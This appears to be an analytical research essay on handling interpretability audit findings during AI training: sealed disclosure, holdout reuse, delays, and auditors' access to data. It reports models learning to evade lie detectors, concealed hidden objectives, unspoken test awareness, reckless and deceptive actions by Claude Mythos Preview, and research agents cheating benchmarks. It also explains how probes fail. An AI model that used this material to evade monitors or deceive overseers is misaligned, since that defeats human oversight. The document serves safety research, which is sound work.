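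The same distinction applies to models. One confirmed attempt to copy the weights to an outside server should be enough for the officer to act, but a higher reading on a probe for test awareness should not, because probes give false alarms. With MacDermott's numbers, an aligned model fails each audit 10% of the time. If the results were independent, audits on days 25, 50 and 75 would produce at least one false alarm in 27% of runs. If the officer acted only when a model failed two independent tests on the same day, that figure would drop to 3%, and the first audit would still catch 81% of misaligned models. The auditors can run the second test on the copy they already have, without alerting anyone.

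Disclosure should go no further than the danger requires. The people using the model need an order to stop and perhaps a list of systems to check, but not the probe's reading. The holder of the findings should see everything. At first, the training team learns only that the run has paused, and the holder decides later how much to tell them for a repair. If the model has already broken into another company's systems, the officer should tell the security staff whatever helps them, even if that ruins the audit. Similarly, the FDA says trial sponsors should normally discuss unplanned changes with the agency first, but should act as quickly as possible when patients are in imminent danger.

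People will be tempted to use the exception just to see findings early. Each use should automatically pause the run and go into a permanent record, which would deter anyone who was only curious. The exception should never cover good news. A drug trial may stop early because patients on the placebo are missing out on a treatment that works, but a clean audit on day 50 can wait until day 100 without harming anyone.

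If the officer reveals a finding to the training team, the auditors should no longer count the test that produced it as held out. They would have to judge the finished model with a test they had kept in reserve, and tell whoever decides on the release why they switched tests.

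## How can a fault be repaired if the training team is not shown the finding?

The training team can often repair a fault without seeing the finding if someone who has seen it tells them what to work on. A board committee, regulator or certifier could give the team only a verdict, or could also share the kind of fault, a separate test that reproduces it, or a suspected cause. Any information that helps the team repair the model may also help them get it through the next audit with the fault still there. A suspected cause is usually best to share, because it directs the team to the training data or the rewards rather than the probe, but auditors often don't know the cause.

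### What the recipient can pass back

Suppose auditors find that a model hides failed steps when it reports on long coding tasks. A probe at one layer detected signs of this, and the auditors suspect the cause is a grading program that gives full marks to any report claiming success.

| What the team receives | What it can repair | What it could learn about the audit |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict: "failed" | Very little. It can discard the run, or change something and hope | That this version is over the limit |
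| The kind of fault: "hides failed steps" | It can search for data and rewards that might encourage this | Which behaviour the audit covers |
| A separate test: 200 short tasks in which the model tends to hide failures | It can compare several repairs and keep the one that works | What the fault looks like from outside, but not how the probe detects it |
| A suspected cause: the grading program | It can correct the program | Almost nothing |
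| The full evidence | Anything the team knows how to repair, and it can also challenge the auditors' mistakes | Everything, including the layer and direction |

The training team needs only the audit's verdict, not the details, when the company doesn't intend to repair the model. If two independent methods indicate that a model is pursuing a hidden objective, discarding the model may be safer than trying to train the objective out.

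When the recipient tells the training team what kind of fault was found, it can choose how precise to be. A broad description, such as "dishonest about its own work", reveals less about the audit than a specific one, such as "hides failed steps in coding reports". The broad description may also lead to a broader repair, but the team will have to search much longer for the source.

A separate test is hard to build for a fault that doesn't show in behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so, its answers could look normal, so a test that reproduced the fault would have needed to read the model's internals. The auditors could give the team a second, weaker probe, but it might respond to the same signs as the one they kept.

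A suspected cause can be wrong. If the team corrects the grading program and the model fails again, they have used up an audit only to learn that the fault lies elsewhere.

Nobody can check whether the auditors made a mistake without the full evidence, and a mistake can look like concealment by the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes meant to read whether a model knows the true answer. Probes fitted only on compliant examples scored near zero at the model's final layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so they ranked true and false almost backwards. An auditor could conclude from this that the model had learned to hide what it knew. But probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive examples scored 1.000, even on a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely. A training team told only that its model had failed could not have spotted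 the error. Interpretability researchers who don't work on the audited model should therefore check the full evidence before anyone sends the team a verdict.

### Anthropic's three-way separation

Anthropic has a rule for repairing faults while protecting the audits that find them. Its *Alignment Risk Update* of April 2026 compares the rule to the way machine learning researchers divide data into a training set, a validation set for tuning, and a test set for the final check. Audits and the monitoring of training and deployment serve as the test set. When one of them reveals a fault, the company builds a simple, static evaluation that recreates the fault and tries repairs on it. The data for the repair come from a third source, separate from both the evaluation and the audit or monitoring that revealed the fault.

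In the coding example, the audit would cover long programming sessions. The static evaluation might be the 200 short tasks, and the repair data might teach the model to admit mistakes in laboratory notes or travel bookings. If the model then became more honest on the short tasks, it would have learned something beyond the repair data. If it also became more honest in the audit, the auditors would have a second, stronger sign that the repair was real.

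Anthropic treats simple faults less strictly. If a model refuses too many harmless requests, the company adds training data that show the right behaviour. If a model cheats in a training exercise, the company corrects the exercise. It reserves the slower approach for subtle faults and tries to establish their cause first. For example, models had been refusing requests for help with AI safety research. The company traced this to an imbalance between two sets of safety data, which had taught the models to refuse prompts written in a certain style. It showed that the style caused the refusals, then corrected the imbalance without training on any AI safety research data. The company took several months to address blackmail, using training data very different from the blackmail test.

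This approach can leave faults in place. Anthropic has deliberately not tried to correct some behaviour, such as whistleblowing, because it hasn't done enough work on the causes.

The rule separates sets of data, but the same researcher could still read the audit, write the static evaluation and choose the repair data. That researcher would find it hard not to aim the repair at the audit. The evaluation also starts from something an audit or a monitor observed. If its author copied the audit's prompts and changed a few names, tuning a repair to the evaluation would be nearly the same as tuning it to the audit. An outside recipient could reduce both risks by having someone who has seen the finding build the evaluation, and giving the training team only that evaluation.

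A rule like this can also be broken by accident, as it was when reward programs gained access to chains of thought. Redwood Research warns that there are many ways developers can unintentionally put training pressure on properties they meant to hold out, and that their evaluations could then badly mislead them.

### The retraining of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic applied the approach to Claude Mythos Preview after early versions behaved recklessly in internal use. The company added several training exercises that tempt the model to give itself extra permissions, destroy things while cleaning up or getting round an obstacle, or go beyond its task, and that penalise it if it does. In some, the misbehaviour has already happened when the model takes over, and the model has to admit what went wrong and avoid making things worse.

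The company says it designed these exercises to be unlike its evaluations and did not tune them against any evaluation. This was stricter than its usual method, which allows tuning on the static evaluation. The company also did not try to make the exercises imitate the internal work where the incidents had happened, so any improvement there would have to come from the model generalising from the exercises.

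The exercises give no reward for completing the task, so a model would gain nothing by covertly breaking a rule to finish it. Training on them therefore shouldn't teach the model to misbehave more covertly. This is a sensible precaution, but if other exercises reward finished work, a model could still benefit from covert shortcuts there.

The repair seems to have reduced the fault without fully removing it. According to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic describes the final model as "greatly improved" but adds that reckless and deceptive behaviours "do not appear to be completely absent". In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5, did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in behavioural tests and still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. The improvement is also hard to credit to the new exercises alone, because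 Anthropic thought that errors in building its training exercises might have contributed to the problem and was correcting those separately.

The incidents happened inside Anthropic, and the training staff who wrote the exercises evidently knew what had gone wrong. But if Anthropic's description is accurate, they used little information beyond the kind of misbehaviour involved. This suggests that the recipient of a finding could sometimes tell the training team the kind of fault, withhold the evidence, and still get a useful repair.

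All of this is Anthropic's account of its own work. Redwood Research argues that alignment assessments at Anthropic and other developers must improve before anyone can rely on them for more dangerous models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026 downgraded the safety verdict the company had given itself in February.

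### Repairing a fault from scores alone

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment with AI research agents is closer to the case of a training team that has not seen the finding. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) told the agents which fault to correct, which three to five benchmarks would measure it, and how the model scored at the start. An agent could then train a small model for about half an hour using its own method. A separate program scored the result on each benchmark without showing the agent any test questions.

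The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each of ten faults. The best method for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, closed 26% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, and the best method for reward hacking closed 96%. On the benchmarks hidden from the agents, the leading method beat the original model for all ten faults. The researchers then used those benchmarks to choose which methods to study further, so only the later Petri audits were a fully held-out test.

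These results are good evidence that detailed scores can guide a repair even when the test stays secret. But the researchers excluded 2.4% of the 1,601 runs they monitored because the agents had cheated. Some had resubmitted an unchanged method so that noise in the scoring might raise its result, and others had built training data to imitate a benchmark. A human team under pressure to release a model might be tempted to do the same.

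The faults in the study all show in what a model writes or does, and they have public benchmarks, but there is no such benchmark for a hidden objective. In a separate post on automated research, Anthropic says the key bottleneck is designing tests that agents can optimise against without overfitting. A recipient of interpretability findings would need the same kind of test before it could give the training team a useful score.

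### How a test wears out

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data to show the problem with repeatedly using the same held-out data. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 attributes and a randomly chosen label, and split them evenly into a training set and a holdout set. Because the attributes were unrelated to the labels, no method could predict labels correctly more than 50% of the time on new data.

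An imaginary analyst looks for attributes that seem to predict the label in the training set and keeps only those that also seem to predict it in the holdout set. A few hundred attributes pass both checks by luck. The analyst combines the best 500 into one classifier and measures its accuracy on the same holdout set. The classifier appears to be right more than 63% of the time, but on fresh data it does no better than chance. The holdout result is misleading because the analyst used the holdout set to choose the attributes, even without training on it.

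Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst may do anything with the training set but can consult the holdout set only through the algorithm. For each question, such as the accuracy of a classifier, it compares the average on the two sets and checks whether

$$\left|\text{holdout average} - \text{training average}\right| > T + \text{noise}$$

where $T$ is a small tolerance, such as 4 percentage points. If the gap is smaller than that, the algorithm returns the training average, which the analyst already knew. If it is larger, the analyst has probably overfitted, and the algorithm returns the holdout average with some random noise added. Every such correction uses up one unit of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

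Suppose a classifier scores 70% on the training set. If it scores 69% on the holdout set, the analyst will probably see "70%" and learn almost nothing about the holdout data. If it scores 55%, the analyst sees a noisy figure near 55% and loses a unit of budget. The noise hides any single record's contribution, and the budget stops the analyst from repeating the same question to average out the noise.

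In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the true accuracy. When the researchers gave 20 attributes a weak but real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The researchers used a smaller tolerance than their proof requires and a different kind of noise, so the experiment shows that the method can work at those settings but doesn't guarantee that it always will.

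They also analysed a simpler method, SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no. It stops after a fixed number of questions or a fixed number of failures, whichever comes first. This is close to verdict-only disclosure with a limit on refusals. The proof counts the different histories of answers that an analyst could have seen. If a question chosen in advance has a probability of at most $\beta$ of getting a misleading answer, and there are $\ell$ possible histories, then for a question chosen after seeing the earlier answers

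$$P(\text{misleading answer}) \le \ell\,\beta$$

Twenty yes-or-no answers can form about a million different sequences, but only 211 of them contain two or fewer failures. By this measure, limiting failures as well as questions protects a test much better than limiting questions alone.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover an audit

The bound is useful when $\beta$ is tiny, which requires a lot of data. With 10,000 independent test cases, the chance that a holdout average is off by 4 points or more is at most about one in 40 trillion. Even with a million possible histories, the bound stays below one in 30 million. In MacDermott's example, a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing. Applied to that figure, the same bound would rise to 80% after three earlier verdicts and exceed 100% after a fourth, at which point it would guarantee nothing.

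A deeper problem is that training may move the signs of a fault to where a probe doesn't measure them. More data would not solve this, because the probe would detect nothing on new prompts either, and the score would hold up while the model remained misaligned. Thresholdout would not help, since it protects against scores that would fall on new cases from the same source.

The proof also assumes that the analyst learns about the holdout data only through the algorithm, but a training team can learn about an audit from a colleague, a published paper or the last model's failure.

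Companies can still use a budget, with auditors deciding beforehand how many failures they will report from a test before they retire it. Auditors could also copy the way Thresholdout compares two scores. If a team has its own static evaluation, it already knows how its model scores there, so the auditors could report only whether the held-out audit agrees. The team learns very little about the audit while the two agree, but if they disagree, it learns that its repair has probably fitted the evaluation without fixing the fault.

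### What models learn from a detector

Feedback from a detector can make a model more honest or only better at avoiding detection. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) investigates which conditions lead to each outcome. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes this FAR experiment.

The researchers built about 65,000 examples in which a user asks a question and receives either a truthful answer or a lie. They used 5% of these to train a lie detector on a language model's activations, and the detector then helped label the rest. Simulated labellers preferred a lie to the truth about 73% of the time if the detector had missed the lie, but strongly preferred the truth if the detector had caught it. The researchers trained models on these preferences, mainly an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, and counted how often the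 trained models lied.

The researchers compared two training methods. With GRPO, a model writes several answers to each question and learns from the ones that score best, so it can discover what gets past the detector. With DPO, it learns from pairs of answers written in advance and never tries out its own.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
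|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying jumped abruptly once the detector became too weak. With DPO, lying rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

Penalizing models for drifting away from an honest reference model also reduced lying. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to models whose answers were about 90% undetected lies, and a strong penalty brought lying down towards zero. The penalty made much less difference when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

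During training, the detector influenced only the labels for a reward model, which then trained the models that answered questions. Some of those models still learned to evade it. Passing a finding through an intermediary may therefore be weak protection if the training team can keep trying and see the result each time. A team with unlimited attempts resembles GRPO, while a team that receives one fixed package of information is more like DPO. The comparison is loose, since people, unlike a training algorithm, can understand a fault, but it supports limiting the number of attempts as well as the detail disclosed.

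Many of the evasive models' lies still scored higher on the detector than truthful answers did, but just below the threshold for counting as a lie. A lower threshold would have caught them, though it would also have produced more false alarms. An auditor could use a lower threshold in the final audit than in any test the team has seen.

Cundy and Gleave's results come from one dataset and fairly small models that had already learned to be honest. They expect the exact threshold to vary between datasets, and larger models might learn to evade a detector from fewer missed lies. The detector also always read the original model's activations, so a trained model could evade it only by changing what it wrote. An interpretability audit reads the trained model's own activations, which training can also change.

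*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reviews several other studies with similarly mixed results. In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by penalising what a probe detected. In 2025, Gupta and Jenner found that models could learn to evade standard linear probes during reinforcement learning, but that probes combining evidence across a whole response resisted this.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes of a model's internal signals to reward it for retracting or correcting hallucinations, the false claims that models make up. Hallucinations fell by 58% when the system also stepped in while the model was writing and chose the best of 32 samples, and by 31% without the interventions. This is a substantial repair, but a model that makes things up is not necessarily hiding anything, so the result is weaker evidence about faults that a model conceals.

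A probe can degrade even when the model wasn't trained against it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which a probe failed after reinforcement learning that never used the probe. Keeping a finding from the team therefore doesn't guarantee the probe will work on the next model, so auditors need to recheck it on each new model.

### Keeping the best methods in reserve

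Cundy and Gleave suggest that developers who train with lie detectors use detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, prefer methods like DPO, and keep the model close to an honest reference. They also recommend a held-out monitor to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

Some alignment researchers would train directly on almost none of their detection methods, use some repeatedly to guide repairs, and save the best for detecting when the repairs aren't working. They would hold those back because every repair guided by a method puts some pressure on the model to evade it, and a wrong answer would do the most harm at the release decision. A recipient outside the training team would be well placed to keep the reserved methods, because the team couldn't then use them early by mistake.

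*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that would suit the reserve. It detects which answer a model recognises as correct, even when the model gives a different one, so it can reveal a model that is deliberately underperforming. A model can be trained to evade the method, so it works best if nobody has trained against it. It also needs the model's base version or an honest checkpoint for comparison. A company that wanted an outside auditor to use the method would have to save whichever is used and give the auditor access to it.

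If the company reserves its best detection method for the final audit, the training team has to make repairs with weaker tools. The team will investigate more false alarms and miss some faults until the final audit, when they are hardest to correct. If only the reserved method can detect a fault, the company must either discard the model or use that method to guide a repair and find another for the next audit.

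Researchers could use models with planted faults, such as those in *AuditBench*, to check that a reserved method doesn't fail whenever the others do. They would train a model against one detector, then measure how much of the bad behaviour remained and how much of that the other detectors still caught. A detector that caught most of what remained would be a good candidate for the reserve.

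## How long does one finding take under each arrangement?

A finding can reach the training team within a day or two or only after weeks, depending on who hears it first. Suppose the 100-day run from the example of sealed audits consists entirely of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. On day 50, a probe for test awareness gives high readings on many of the model's responses, although the model's written reasoning never mentions a test. The cause, which nobody knows yet, is a batch of faulty exercises that the training team added on day 40.

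Anthropic saw a milder version of this while training Claude Opus 4.6. It monitored learned features for test awareness, and one group of them correctly detected it in about one in 1,000 training transcripts. The flagged transcripts came from a few kinds of exercise, including one where the model had to use a database that nobody had set up and another where it had to prove a theorem it believed was false. The model usually voiced its suspicion, so a person reading its reasoning could have noticed, whereas in the hypothetical run the suspicion shows only in the activations.

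### The five parts of the delay

The auditors first confirm the finding and explain it to the recipient. The recipient decides what to do, and someone instructs the training team. After the team repairs the model, the auditors examine it again. The table shows how many days each step takes, except the repair, which takes longer the more training the team has to redo.

| Who hears first | Confirm | Explain | Decide | Instruct | Audit again | Total |
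|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training team | 1 | 1 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | 0 (assumed) | 1 | 4 |
| Board committee | 1 | 3 (assumed) | 5 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | 1 | 11 |
| Regulator | 3 | 5 (assumed) | 20 (assumed) | 2 (assumed) | 3 | 33 |
| External certifier | 3 | 2 (assumed) | 5 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | 3 | 14 |
| Holder of a sealed report | 1 | 50, including a 49-day wait (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | 1 | 54 |

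The figures for confirming and auditing again are loosely based on real cases. Anthropic's internal review of Claude Mythos Preview took one day and missed the model's worst behaviours. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute spent three working days testing an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 for sabotage of safety research. A weekend could extend that to five calendar days.

The institute's results also suggest a way to check this finding without a probe. When the institute asked Opus 4.6 which of two conversations was a test, the model was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. If the hypothetical model showed the same pattern, the probe's reading would be more believable. It still wouldn't be proof, because a model may be able to spot a test when asked but not consider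 the possibility otherwise.

### Five routes for the same finding

If the auditors go straight to the training team, the team may recognise the faulty exercises at once, because it added them. It stops the run on day 53 and returns to the checkpoint from day 40, losing 13 days of training. This route is the quickest and the most likely to find the cause. But the team learns which probe flagged the problem and on which responses, so a pass on that probe will be weak evidence about the repaired model.

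A board committee gets the finding from its technical advisers, who need time to write an account that directors can judge. The five days for a decision depend on someone calling a special meeting. Without one, if the committee met every 30 days, the finding would wait 15 days on average before the directors discussed it. With a special meeting, the instruction arrives on day 60, and returning to day 40 means losing 20 days of training.

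No current law would clearly oblige the company to report this finding during a run, so the regulator's route assumes examiners who already work at the company. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents limit how long a company may wait, but not how long officials may take to respond. Most of the assumed 20 days are for the company's reply and for rechecking the evidence if the company disputes it. The instruction arrives on day 80, and the repair means losing 40 days of training if the run has continued.

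The certifier is quicker because it only has to decide whether the model would pass as it stands, but it may not be able to decide even that. Anthropic gave the evaluation organisation Apollo Research one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model said it suspected a test so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial new experiments. Those would have taken significant time, and Apollo gave no formal assessment. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi complained that outside testers now get only days. If a model suspected a test without saying so, an outside assessor would have the same difficulty and might take longer to notice it.

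With sealed disclosure, the holder reads the confirmed finding on day 51 and says nothing to the team. A high probe reading alone shouldn't trigger the emergency exception. The run ends on day 100, the holder opens the report, and the matter is decided the next day at a meeting that was already scheduled. Returning to the day-40 checkpoint at that point discards 60 days of training. The benefit of waiting is that the audit on day 100 is still held out.

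### Pausing the run or letting it continue

While the recipient deliberates, the company can stop training or carry on. Stopping leaves computers and staff idle. If the company carries on, it may later throw away the additional training, and a faulty model may do damage inside the company.

Let $D$ be the number of days from the probe's reading to the instruction. Computing for the run costs $c$ a day and its staff cost $s$. During a pause the company can give some of the computers other work, and $u$ is the share that stays idle. Let $p$ be the chance that the company will discard the training done during the delay, and $h$ the expected daily cost of harm from internal use. Then

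$$C_{\text{pause}} = D\,(u c + s)$$

$$C_{\text{continue}} = D\,\bigl(p\,(c + s) + h\bigr)$$

The formula leaves out the ten days of faulty training before the finding because a pause can't recover them. It also assumes that a pause applies to internal use of the model.

Take the board committee's ten days, and assume that computing costs $1 million a day and the staff $200,000. Assume also that 40% of the computers stand idle during a pause and that the company has a 30% chance of discarding the work. Pausing then costs

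$$10 \times (0.4 \times 1 + 0.2) = \$6 \text{ million}$$

and continuing costs

$$10 \times 0.3 \times (1 + 0.2) = \$3.6 \text{ million}$$

plus ten days of possible harm. On these numbers, pausing is worthwhile only if the expected harm exceeds $240,000 a day.

$D$ multiplies both sides, so a slow recipient raises the expected loss from either option without changing which loss is smaller. The harm $h$ can change that, but the company can remove most of it without stopping the run by withdrawing the model from its staff. With $h$ close to zero, continuing has the smaller expected loss until the chance of discarding the work reaches 50%. Blocking internal use immediately and letting training continue is therefore a sensible first response to a single uncertain reading. It may also reveal less than a halt would, since staff lose access to unfinished models for many reasons.

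With the same figures, keeping the finding from the team until the end puts 50 days of training at risk instead of ten. This adds roughly $14.4 million to the expected cost, bringing it to $18 million. If the finding is a false alarm, waiting costs the company nothing.

Lost sales could matter more than any of this, and executives will notice them even if the auditors leave them out. A ten-day pause is certain to delay the release by ten days, while continuing causes that delay only if the company has to redo the work. If the chance of redoing the work is 30%, pausing would lose an expected $7 million more than continuing for each $1 million of daily sales.

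### Why auditors need the trainers' data

The table assumes that the auditors can do their part in about a day, whoever receives the result. They can do so only if they have the training data and understand how the team used it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes an exercise that compared teams of auditors with different kinds of access.

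Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They first gave it invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring any recipe that contains chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors, and it also exploited the other five without any reward. They also trained it to conceal its objective. Four teams who knew none of this then had about three days to investigate the model.

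| Team | Access | Hours until it found the key documents | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries to the model only | Never, after more than 14 | More than 70 |

The three successful teams all found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts they received. Team 3 found them without looking inside the model. It wrote the start of an answer as if the model were privately noting what not to mention, and the model's continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was then ready to search the data for those terms, but it first found the documents by searching for an invented person's name that kept turning up.

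Team 4 came close when it noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but it identified fewer than 15% of the odd behaviours and never found their cause. Without the training data, it couldn't rule out that someone had trained each oddity into the model separately. Its members came from outside Anthropic, so their experience may have differed too. However, Team 3 had the weights but in practice only queried the model, which suggests that access to the data explains most of the difference in results.

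In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the game, Anthropic calls access to training data crucial but advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. The times depended partly on luck. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team, which Marks and colleagues split because a member in New York had solved the puzzle before most of the others, in California, were awake. The teams were also allowed to train their sparse autoencoders beforehand, and the table excludes that time.

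The result is now dated, and it came from an artificial fault whose explanation could be found in the training data. A real model may pick up test awareness from thousands of exercises, none of which mentions it. The estimates of one day to confirm a finding and one day to explain it are therefore optimistic. But outsiders may depend less on the training data as tools like Anthropic's natural language autoencoders improve.

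Auditors sometimes need more than data to explain a finding. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a worrying feature fired more strongly than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people read the worst ones. In one transcript, the model had to make a change that involved deleting files. A bug in the exercise had left it without a tool for deleting them, and it emptied them instead. As it considered doing so, a feature that the researchers associate with guilt over wrongdoing became active. An auditor who didn't know which tools the exercise was supposed to provide might have spent days on the wrong explanation, that the model was knowingly getting round a restriction.

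### What the newer tools can do

*AuditBench*, the 2026 collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, provides more recent evidence on tools. The researchers gave an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, ordinary chat access to each model and, in most cases, one extra tool. They counted a run as a success if any of the agent's final guesses, up to ten, described the hidden behaviour. None of the tools searched the training data, so the agent was in a similar position to Team 4 in this respect.

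With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. With its best tool, which had the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format, it succeeded in 58.0%. Having the model write the user's next message gave 53.2%, and supplying the first words of the model's answer gave 51.6%. In all three cases, a second model wrote many varied prompts and ran them for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat.

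Interpretability tools helped less. The five that the researchers tried raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent perform slightly worse on models with stronger training in concealment. On the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then gone through this stronger training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

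The agent's poor use of its tools was part of the trouble. One planted behaviour was to write code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Someone who had built the coding exercises might have seen the connection. *AuditBench*'s accompanying post adds that agents often tried a tool only five to ten times before going back to conversation.

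These success rates probably understate what skilled auditors could do, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model and the agent had to start from nothing, whereas the auditors in the example already have a suspicion to test. But a probe reading is only a clue, and the agent mostly failed after it already had clues. Explaining a finding may therefore be harder to speed up than detecting it. The results also support giving auditors good behavioural tools along with their probes.

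### How a question gives away a suspicion

Auditors who lack the data have to ask the training team for it, and the request can reveal what they suspect. Suppose the run uses 400 kinds of exercise, and on day 51 the auditors ask for the records of four that involve missing files. The team learns that the day 50 audit found something and that the fault is likely in those four kinds, 1% of the total. The team may not know that the fault is test awareness, but it would probably find out if the auditors also asked which prompts look artificial.

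This does little harm if the auditors are right about the cause, because the team will fix the exercises. It's worse if they're wrong, or if they ask where the awareness shows up. The team might then make the prompts the auditors asked about look less like tests. The readings would fall on those prompts, but the model would still recognise the others as tests.

The auditing game gives some idea of how small a hint can reveal a finding. Marks and colleagues didn't tell the teams that they would be timed on one key discovery, because that would have told them there was one to make. But the instructions did mention "potentially concerning" behaviours. The researcher on Team 1 put similar words into a prompt and looked at which features became active, and the second prompt led to the answer. A training team could learn from an auditor's wording just as these auditors learned from the organisers'.

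Standing access would remove most of these questions. Before the run starts, the company gives the auditors a continuously updated copy of the training data, the reward programs and the log of changes, and the training team can't see what the auditors open. In the example, the auditors would compare the checkpoints from before and after the readings rose, look up what changed in between and find the batch from day 40 themselves. If this cut the explanation to the board from three days to one, which is again an assumption, the instruction would arrive on day 58.

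The auditors would still need help with things that nobody wrote down, like the missing deletion tool. An engineer who knows the training system but doesn't work on this run could explain them. If only the training team knows something, the auditors could ask the team about it in routine questions sent after every audit. These would cover many exercises the auditors don't suspect, so that the important one doesn't stand out. This would waste some of the team's time. The data is also valuable to competitors, so outside auditors would probably have to read it on the company's premises, and someone independent of the training team would have to check how they use it.

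Standing access would help most when the recipient is outside the company, because without it, a regulator or certifier has to send every question through people who may pass it on. It wouldn't shorten the deliberation that takes up most of the regulator's time, or the wait for a freeze.

### The arrangements side by side

Each delay below is the time from the probe's reading to the instruction, under the assumed figures above. The other entries are judgements based on how each arrangement works today or, for sealed disclosure, could work.

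| First recipient | Delay | Expertise | Power to stop a run | Risk of suppression | Information returned to trainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training team | 3 days | High, and it knows the data | Usually, with its managers' agreement | High, because it wants the model to succeed | Everything |
| Board committee | 10 days | Low without its own advisers | Depends on its mandate, and may cover only release | Moderate, because executives may filter what it hears | An instruction, or more if it orders a repair |
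| Regulator | 30 days | Mixed, with few specialists | Limited under current laws, which mostly concern released models | Low within the company, but officials may face political pressure | Little at first, and possibly the evidence if the company objects |
| External certifier | 11 days | Can be high, but few people are qualified | None, since it can only refuse a certificate | Moderate while the company chooses and pays it | A verdict in principle, but a full report under most current proposals |
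| Holder of a sealed report | 53 days | Depends on the holder | Only in an emergency | Low if the auditors publish a code for each report | Nothing until the freeze, then everything |
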